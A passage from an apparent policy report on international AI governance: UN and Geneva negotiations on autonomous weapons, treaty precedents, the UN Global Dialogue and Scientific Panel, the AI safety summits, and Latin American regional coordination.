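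People have proposed shared definitions and a common form for reporting incidents for AI, but the cyber record on both of these modest ideas is discouraging. Argentina, Cuba, Iran and others wanted a common glossary of cyber terms. The United States, Britain, the EU and Australia criticized the idea, and the OEWG instead encouraged states to share their national views on terminology. UN officials produced an example of a standard message for contacts in the directory in March 2025, but states have yet to agree on a template, even a voluntary one. Governments that struggle to agree on a message format will probably also struggle to agree on what counts as a dangerous failure of an AI model.

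The directory took eleven years from the first mention of national contacts to its launch. More encouragingly, regional organisations had already tried the idea, so delegates in New York could argue from experience. A small coalition could do the same for an AI incident form that it had already used. El Salvador or Brazil might be well placed to guide the form through the negotiations in New York, if the coalition had involved them early enough that they wanted to do so.

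## What happens when a majority votes without the major military powers

Autonomous weapons are a better test of what a majority could achieve by outvoting the great powers than the UN's cyber talks, which run by consensus. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2017, in an expert group where every state has a veto. Since 2023 they have also voted on them every year in the General Assembly. The two forums cover the same subject with most of the same states, and differ mainly in procedure.

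### Why the Geneva group moves slowly

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the expert group meets, has 128 parties, including the United States, China, Russia and India. This membership is the best argument for using the convention, since a rule made there could apply to the armies most likely to use the weapons. But Human Rights Watch (2024) says a handful of major military powers have repeatedly used their vetoes to block proposals to negotiate a binding instrument.

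The group has also had little time and a vague task. In November 2023 the parties allowed the group at most 20 days of meetings over the next two years to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let states work on parts of a text without admitting that it might become a treaty.

The group's Dutch chair still made some progress with a "rolling text", which he revised from session to session. Many states favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, said the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That same week all 128 parties accepted a text that defines the weapons, as AFP's *UN agrees text on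 lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The parties had taken nine years to reach that point and had still not begun negotiating a treaty.

### From Belén to New York

In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference on autonomous weapons for Latin American and Caribbean governments in Belén. In the Belén Communiqué, they called for states to urgently negotiate a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and for meaningful human control over the use of force. Caribbean and West African governments adopted similar texts over the next fourteen months. The communiqué was not binding, but it gave the region's diplomats a shared position to take to the UN General Assembly, where no single state could block them.

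Austria led a cross-regional group that brought the first resolution to the General Assembly that autumn. Latin American and Caribbean states have since been prominent sponsors, making up 9 of the 27 in 2024 and 12 of the 31 in 2025. Brazil, Costa Rica and Mexico were sponsors in both years.

The table shows the final votes and which of eight states (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, the United States, China, Russia and India) voted against or abstained. The names for 2024 come from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and those for 2025 from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

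| Resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining | Against, among the eight | Abstaining, among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | India, Russia | China |
| 79/62, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia | China, India |
| 80/57, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, United States | Argentina, China |

Published lists usually name only the states that opposed a text or abstained, so a state missing from the last two columns either voted in favour or did not vote. Brazil, Chile and Mexico never appear in those columns. India opposed the first resolution, abstained on the next, and did neither in 2025. The United States supported the 2023 and 2024 texts but opposed the one in 2025. In autumn 2026 another resolution received 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

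Some countries that are not great powers also had doubts. In 2024 Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained, probably because they saw these weapons as part of their defence against Russia. Of the six, only Poland abstained again in 2025.

These majorities voted for modest steps, and none of the resolutions started talks on a treaty. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The 2024 resolution added two days of informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended. In 2025 the Assembly called on the convention's parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations", but did not order any more consultations of its own.

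The Assembly could have started negotiations by vote. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blames a few heavily armed states, which demanded changes that narrowed that year's text. The sponsors also wrote the resolution to support the Geneva group rather than compete with it. They seem to have wanted a large majority and the military powers' continued participation more than a strong text. They gave up much of the advantage of voting, and the United States still voted against a modest text in 2025.

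### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

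Russia had blocked the agenda on the opening day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to the proposal after that. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account is the most detailed:

- **Early in the week:** a clear majority backed a proposal to "negotiate" a binding "protocol" by 2028.
- **Thursday evening:** the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
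- **Friday afternoon:** the proposal was for a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- **About 2:00 on Saturday morning:** states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- **By 3:30:** "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

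Russia's delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The parties now have until 2028 to work out an instrument whose content and legal force are undecided. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see it as falling short. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

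The majority made nearly all the concessions because it wanted an agreement and Russia did not need one. Three years of lopsided votes in New York had not changed that. The votes may have helped increase the number of states willing to negotiate, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the war in Ukraine, which has made the subject much more urgent.

States that want a treaty could still pursue one outside the convention. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, is a good precedent. Argentina and Costa Rica helped initiate it, but in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at its final conference. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020. However, the supporters of that treaty already had a finished text, while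 the states that met in Geneva in 2026 had not even agreed to negotiate one.

### Military AI and nuclear command

Besides autonomous weapons, armies use AI to analyse intelligence, suggest targets and plan operations. The Netherlands and South Korea have promoted wider discussion of these uses through summits on responsible AI in the military domain and resolutions in the General Assembly.

The summits on military AI produce voluntary texts, which have become more specific while losing the support of the states with the most advanced military AI. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States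 nor China did.

The Assembly resolutions have not lost support in the same way. The first passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with the United States in favour. The second passed a year later by 167 to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against and Argentina abstaining. It set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026.

American diplomats objected that even this might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). This is an objection to global control of AI in general, not just of weapons, so Washington could make it just as easily against even a mild resolution on frontier safety.

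A more demanding resolution, adopted the same day in December 2025, received less support. It was the Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order the use of nuclear weapons. It "demanded" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it.

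These votes may seem odd because Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle in 2024. The three Western powers presumably objected more to the Assembly telling them how to run their nuclear forces than to human control itself. If so, a majority can't count on a state to support a rule just because it already claims to follow it. Some of the 44 abstentions probably came from allies who rely on American nuclear protection, so the text's demands probably don't fully explain the drop from 167 votes to 118.

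### Two treaties made without the great powers

People who want middle powers to go ahead on AI often cite the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, and the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines. Both treaties show that states can make law without waiting for the great powers, but they worked for reasons that apply only partly to frontier AI.

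Mexico led the negotiations on the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The treaty opened for signature in 1967, and all 33 states in the region have since joined. None of them had nuclear weapons, so they gave up only the option of acquiring them. They also controlled the territory that the ban covered, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect their nuclear materials.

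The great powers did not join the Treaty of Tlatelolco itself, but it depended on them too. By 1979 all five recognised nuclear powers had ratified a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. This was in their interest, because the treaty made it less likely that more countries would get the bomb. Even under these favourable conditions, progress was slow. Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, were not fully bound by the treaty until 1994.

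The landmine ban is closer to the situation in Geneva, because it grew out of a failure in the same convention. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only to limited restrictions on mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing state to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 and sign a complete ban. The negotiators met in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for exceptions and didn't get them. It stayed out, as did Russia, China and India. 122 states signed the ban in December 1997.

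Many of those states owned, made or had used mines, so the treaty changed what its own members did, and they destroyed tens of millions of mines. Mines were also cheap weapons that most armies could do without, and campaigners could show the public people maimed by them. The ban also had some effect on states outside it. Legal trade in mines almost stopped, and the United States largely gave up using them, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

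The mine ban has weakened where members feel most threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the treaty because Russia never accepted it and uses mines in Ukraine. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly still endorsed the treaty by 159 votes to 1, but 19 states abstained. States find it hard to keep a rule when a neighbour that never accepted it gains an advantage by ignoring it. This is a serious problem for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Cheap drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, so armies will be much more reluctant to give up autonomous weapons than they were to give up mines.

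### What frontier AI lacks

The states most likely to make a strict rule on frontier models do not host their development. American and Chinese companies build the models in countries that would probably not join. Latin American governments could follow Tlatelolco closely by all banning the training of dangerous models on their territory, but no company trains frontier models there. The ban might stop developers from moving to the region to escape rules elsewhere. It would not change what developers do in California or Hangzhou, and it would not keep out a model that escaped its developer's control.

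The conditions that helped the landmine ban are mostly missing as well. Governments and companies regard frontier AI as one of the most valuable technologies they could have, and as hard to give up. The worst harms that safety advocates fear have not happened, so campaigners have no equivalent of the mine victims. Inspectors can count mines in a depot, but they would need the developer's cooperation to find out what an unreleased model can do.

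The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may be a relevant precedent. A majority of UN members, including most of Latin America, adopted it by vote in 2017. By October 2025 it had 74 parties, none with nuclear weapons. Supporters hope it will slowly make these weapons less acceptable, but no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it. A frontier AI treaty that only countries without frontier developers joined would start from much the same position.

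Unlike nuclear powers, which don't need to sell their warheads abroad, AI companies want to sell their products in countries that might join a treaty, such as Brazil. A treaty could therefore set conditions on market access, as a smaller coalition might. Its force would then come from its members' markets and laws rather than from how many countries vote for it at the UN.

Middle powers could also seek a bargain closer to the one in Tlatelolco's protocol. They would promise not to host training above an agreed level, and in return the United States and China would promise to test their models and not use them to coerce members. Both countries might like this arrangement because it would limit the number of their rivals. But many developing countries want more computing power of their own, so they would probably see it as an agreement to stay behind. The American and Chinese promises would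 also be hard to check.

### What would count as success

For autonomous weapons, the most complete success would be a binding protocol by 2028 that both the United States and Russia joined, but that looks very unlikely after the Review Conference. A more realistic success would be a treaty outside the convention, not just another resolution with 160 votes, and its members would need to include several states that make or buy armed drones. Its supporters would then need to show that it had led members to cancel or change weapons, and preferably that some non-members had changed their exports or military rules too.

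The standard for frontier AI should be similar. A rule that a majority makes without the United States and China succeeds if it leads a developer in either country to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a release after a failed test or reporting an incident it would have kept private. It could also succeed in a smaller way if national regulators copied its definitions and thresholds into law. Researchers could check for both, though they would need to rule out that the company acted because of its own government or its customers.

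## What AI resolutions, the Global Dialogue and the summits have changed

Since 2023, governments have discussed civilian AI in the UN General Assembly and at a series of summits, each with a different host. None of the UN texts has yet made a developer test, report or delay anything. The first two summits, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, did lead a few developers to change what they did. Both took place while the United States still supported this kind of diplomacy.

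### Five UN texts

| Text | Led by | Adopted | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States, with more than 120 co-sponsors | Without a vote | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China, with more than 140 co-sponsors | Without a vote | Helping poorer countries build capacity |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia, as co-facilitators | Without a vote | Digital policy in general, including the decision to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue |
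| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain, as co-facilitators | Without a vote | How the Panel and the Dialogue work |
| Draft on AI governance, November 2026 | Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea among the co-sponsors | 79 to 57 in committee | The UN's role in bringing countries together on AI |

In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution. The American text comes closest to restricting anything. It calls on states and "stakeholders", presumably including companies, to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The call also covers systems that pose undue risks to human rights, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution encourages testing before deployment, but it doesn't name any system that fails its human rights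 standard or assign anyone to identify one.

The Chinese resolution calls for richer countries to share knowledge and resources, and for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which many readers took as criticism of American controls on chip exports. Neither resolution limits what a model may be able to do, and both leave out military AI.

### What Costa Rica and Spain gave up

The Compact left most details of the Panel and the Dialogue to later negotiations, which Maritza Chan of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez of Spain led, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The successive drafts show what the two had to concede.

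The June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) provided for a resolution on AI governance that would take account of the first two Dialogues. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* explains that a declaration replaced the resolution in July. The final text in August provided only for the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to hold consultations to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". CADE describes the resolution as a contentious point in the talks.

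A resolution would not have bound any company either, but a majority of states could have passed one by vote and included whatever they wanted on frontier models. Common understandings require states to agree, so the change brought back something close to the consensus rule.

The exclusion of military AI also became wider. It applied to the resolution itself in the June draft, but the UN General Assembly's final *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) extends it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. If a company sells the same frontier model to a hospital and an army, the Panel may study only the sale to the hospital. The Panel is also not meant to test models itself, since its job is to synthesise and analyse existing research.

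The co-facilitators protected the Panel's independence fairly well. An earlier draft would have let a committee of 20, half of them nominated by states, choose the experts, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. In the final version, the secretary-general recommends 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The EU had made scientific independence a priority. The G77 said it had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its demand for capacity-building, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records.

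These concessions secured a consensus in August 2025, but American support did not last. On 24 September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The US government stayed away from the Dialogue's launch the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

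In February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the Panel's members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 UN members did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Mexico regretted that a vote had been held, as did Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China.

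### The vote of November 2026

The Assembly's latest text on AI split its members much more evenly. In late November, its economic committee approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

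The text is mild. It supports the Panel and the Dialogue, and affirms both the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development and the need to protect human rights throughout an AI system's life. Much of the opposition was about procedure. Ireland, for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had taken place. Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus. The United States objected more to the content, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

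Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few states and corporations. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates that the Panel and the Dialogue already had. Paraguay voted against it, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

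The vote is mainly useful as a sign of how hard it will be to reach the common understandings due in 2027. If states divide over a text this weak, partly because of who wrote it, they will probably find it harder to agree on anything specific about frontier models.

Governments are paying more attention to AI at the UN. In the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier. More of them spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The UN's own work probably explains little of this increase, given what AI companies released in those four years.

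### The first Dialogue

According to CADE, 163 delegations, including more than 60 ministers, attended the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, along with over 1,000 other organisations. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

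The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of emerging convergence found by the co-chairs, López and Tammsaar. Two are the familiar themes of digital divides and human rights, including the protection of children. The third is that AI could do a great deal for sustainable development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, and the fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

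None of the four mentions frontier models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. This matches the priorities in governments' submissions, but speakers in Geneva did raise some of these subjects. Secretary-General António Guterres stressed the need for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, recalled this the next day while co-chairing a session on safety, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. She asked for more disclosure by private developers and for precautionary action against the most severe risks.

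Civil society groups wanted the summary to include red lines on mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The last of these concerns a capability, so it goes further than the prohibitions Latin American organisations had requested before the meeting. It is not among the areas of convergence.

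The most specific Latin American contribution came from Costa Rica's science and technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired the safety session with Finlay. "The world does not need more AI principles", she said, calling instead for a common way to prove that developers and governments were following the existing ones. She argued that whoever holds the most computing power has more influence over which risks people measure, which languages they test in and whose safety certificates count. She also wanted global testing to include the region's varieties of Spanish, its Portuguese and its indigenous and creole languages.

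Bogantes based Costa Rica's proposal for "minimal viable interoperability" by 2027 on this argument. It covers shared terms, incident reports, consistent documentation and multilingual test methods. Later, countries might recognise one another's tests, audits and certificates. She also wanted AI agents to have verifiable identities, actions that auditors can trace and permissions that can be revoked. These measures would be relevant to frontier developers, but she did not propose making them compulsory.

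Two speakers in the same session disagreed about how hard this would be. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said a comparison of a G7 code of conduct for AI developers with a South-East Asian framework had found many more similarities than gaps. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys said his company had tried using an AI model to match up different countries' rules, but it produced only a rough first version. Under one international standard, for example, "transparency" means explaining a model's behaviour, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence.

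Both are probably right, because general principles overlap more than detailed duties do. Developers have to comply with the details, so a shared vocabulary by 2027 would be only a small part of what Bogantes wants.

When a journalist asked what concrete results to expect, López mentioned the summary and a voluntary "AI Partnership Hub", where governments and others list projects they are already running. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said that a global fund on AI would be set up before the next Dialogue but could not say how large. Her best example of a company changing its behaviour, also in the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, involved the chatbot Grok. After people used it to undress women and girls in photographs, India indicated that the app could not operate there with that feature, and the feature was soon disabled.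 In her account, access to India's market made the difference and the UN had no part in it.

Chatham House sees more potential in a "Dialogue of Dialogues", an approach proposed in Geneva that would connect smaller coalitions and existing initiatives. A group of states could agree on a test or a reporting standard, and the UN would help others adopt it. This seems a sensible use of a forum that cannot negotiate, but it depends on a coalition first producing something other states can adopt.

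China has supported the Dialogue from the start. At the launch in 2025 it warned that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", and in February it wanted the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue. China gives up little by taking this position, because the Dialogue's mandate does not limit Chinese developers, while talk of access puts pressure on American export controls. Its support is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a rule on frontier models from the same forum.

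Governments seem closest to agreeing on duties for companies when it comes to protecting children. Tammsaar thought states could set aside political and ideological differences on this issue. Tanner and colleagues describe commitments by advanced economies in summer 2026 to make AI systems safe by design and suitable for their users' age, and to act together against AI-generated images of child abuse. These commitments could change how companies build chatbots but would do little about a model that is dangerous for other reasons.

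### The Scientific Panel

The Panel published a preliminary report a week before the Dialogue, warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities. The Panel also says there are no robust ways to evaluate autonomous agents, and it counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, most of them voluntary and at company level. The harms it identifies include deepfake sexual violence and environmental damage from AI infrastructure.

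The Panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates. Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, are the co-chairs. The Latin American members include Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Ludermir does not represent Brazil. A Latin American government that wants the Panel to study something has to ask in the Assembly, like any other government. Mexico praised the balance of regions and levels of technological development among the members.

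Outsiders' trust in the Panel depends partly on who is on it. Ukraine abstained in February because it believed the expert Russia nominated helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain urged members to publish rules for how they write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements.

The Panel matters mostly because it gives states without their own evaluators an account of AI's risks written by neither a company nor a great power. A regulator in Montevideo can now cite a UN body that says AI agents can't be tested reliably. But much of the evidence on frontier models belongs to the companies that build them, and the Panel has no right to see it.

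### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The summits at first focused narrowly on the most capable models. Later hosts broadened the agenda and attracted more governments, while the declarations contained less about frontier safety.

| Summit | Who supported the declaration | Latin American signatories | Frontier safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Brazil, Chile | A warning of possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models, and a promise to study the risks together |
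| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | Chile, Mexico | A promise to work on thresholds for severe risks, and separate safety commitments by 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay, among others | Little; mostly access, jobs and the environment |
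| New Delhi, February 2026 | Almost 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Brazil, among others | Little; voluntary company commitments on usage data and multilingual testing |

The Seoul commitments are the best evidence that a summit can influence developers. The 16 companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

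Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such frameworks before Seoul. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first ones in February 2025, within days of the deadline. They might have done so eventually anyway, but the timing strongly suggests that the summit had some effect. Within about 16 months of the voluntary promise made at Seoul, California had passed a law requiring large frontier developers to have such frameworks.

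It is much less clear that the frameworks have changed which models companies build or release. The companies set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models have crossed them. Some of the 16 missed the deadline without penalty. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had published full safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

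Latin American governments had little to do with this success. Chile and Mexico signed the ministers' statement, but the commitments came from the companies and the two hosts, Britain and South Korea. South Korea, a middle power, therefore helped to organise one of the few promises that frontier developers have acted on, though it had American support and acted during a short period when companies were willing to cooperate. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and could at least ask each company to report on what it promised in Seoul.

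### The testing network

Governments began setting up institutes to test AI models around the time of the Bletchley summit, and in November 2024 these institutes formed a network in San Francisco. The founding members, most of them middle powers, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

The network's members compare testing methods, mainly by running the same tests on the same models and finding out why their results differ. The network does not approve models. In one exercise, members tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu but not Spanish or Portuguese. A Brazilian or Chilean institute could therefore contribute testing in Portuguese or Spanish, and its staff would learn how to test frontier models. This would meet part of Bogantes's request without waiting for the UN.

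Individual institutes have had some effect on companies. In 2025, for example, American and British government testers found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them. Both governments had cooperation agreements with the company. Belonging to the network does not guarantee Kenya and Singapore the same access, so they may learn good testing methods but have no unreleased models to test.

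### What the US–China talks leave for others

The United States has been willing to discuss AI risks with China while rejecting global governance at the UN. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain under human control, as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

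The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

So far these talks have not visibly constrained any developer either. They still have more potential than the Dialogue, because the two governments have authority over nearly all frontier developers and could act without persuading 191 other states. The talks also suggest that Washington objects more to the UN running discussions of AI safety than to the discussions themselves.

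A working incident channel between the United States and China would benefit other countries, but being outside it would be a serious drawback for them. If a model escaped its developer's control in California, the Chinese government might hear about it within hours, while the Brazilian and Kenyan governments read about it in the press. Middle powers are unlikely to get a seat in the bilateral talks. They could more plausibly ask the two governments to pass on warnings that affect other countries, and to use a definition of an incident that others can adopt. The Global Dialogue in May 2027 would be a suitable place to make these requests, if the United States attends.

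Middle powers could also prepare tests, so that neither superpower would have to accept the other's. Both superpowers might find an evaluation by Singapore or Switzerland easier to trust, though neither has shown any sign of wanting one.

### What would count as a change in conduct

Attending a summit or signing a declaration is weak evidence that a forum has changed a company's behavior, because companies do both for publicity. The evidence would be stronger if a developer kept a promise to do something burdensome that no law required, soon after a forum had asked for it, and similar companies that had made no such promise did not do the same. The frameworks published before the Paris summit partly meet this standard, although they were only a small burden on the companies.

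A delayed release would be better evidence, for example if members of the testing network found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon and its developer publicly cited that finding when it postponed the launch. Researchers could compare the announced and actual release dates, and check whether the developer's own government had also asked for the delay. The case would be especially informative if the testers came from a country such as Japan or Kenya, which could not have compelled the company to cooperate.

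The most realistic test for the UN is incident reporting. States may agree on a common format in 2027, along the lines Costa Rica has proposed. Frontier developers already have to report some serious incidents to authorities in California and the EU, so using a new form for those reports would prove little. Sending the same report to the government of Costa Rica or Kenya when an incident could affect people there would be a real change, since neither American nor European law requires it. A Chinese developer doing this would be even better evidence, because China's government has told the UN for three years that every country should have a say.

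## Do Latin American states act together on AI?

Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean have agreed on several AI texts since 2023. They agree fairly easily on ethics, skills and language data, but find it much harder when a text would require them to take a position on the United States, China or an AI company. Developers would find Costa Rica's proposal for common incident reports harder to ignore if the rest of Latin America made the same request. Latin America and the Caribbean have about 660 million people, more than half of them in Brazil and Mexico.

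### Santiago, Montevideo and Santo Domingo

The main regional effort is a series of ministerial meetings on AI ethics, supported by UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) and the development bank CAF. The first, in October 2023, produced the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), on promoting ethical AI in the region. A year later, in the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), ministers reaffirmed their commitment to AI that respects human rights, the rule of law and democracy. The two meetings also set up a working group and produced a first roadmap for 2024–2025.

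The third meeting took place in Santo Domingo on 25–26 June 2026. According to the OECD's summary of the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), ministers approved a new roadmap for 2026–2027 with five areas:

- how governments regulate and oversee AI
- skills and jobs
- protecting people who are especially vulnerable
- climate change and the environment
- infrastructure

The planned results are practical and fairly small. They include a regional group of specialists on disinformation, a playbook for responding to it quickly, an open online course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. Governments gave themselves 12 months to carry out the plan. None of the results in the OECD's summary concerns frontier models, testing before release or loss of human control.

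Ministers also made the working group permanent and decided to meet every year. But 20 months passed between the second and third meetings, so it is not yet clear that they will keep to this schedule. The Dominican Republic will chair the group for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). A permanent group could later take up frontier safety if governments wanted it to.

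Attendance has been good but incomplete. Twenty countries took part in Montevideo, according to Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024), and more than 20 in Santo Domingo, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026). The UN's regional group has 33 members, so up to about a dozen were missing each time. Argentina, Brazil and Cuba, despite their political differences, all attended a related ministerial meeting in Cartagena, Colombia, in August 2024, but Mexico, El Salvador, Nicaragua and Venezuela did not.

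Federico Lecumberry, a Uruguayan professor of machine learning, welcomed the work on disinformation but told SciDev.Net that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the Santo Domingo text. Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, said the commitments should be judged by how many countries turn them into policy, rather than by how many documents the countries produce. It is too early to judge the new roadmap by that standard.

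### The alliance that Argentina and Paraguay refused

Sovereignty was a main theme four months later in Madrid, where ministers from the Ibero-American countries (Spain, Portugal, Andorra and 19 Latin American states) launched an AI alliance on 3 November 2026. Twenty of the 22 countries supported it, while Argentina and Paraguay stayed out, according to ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026).

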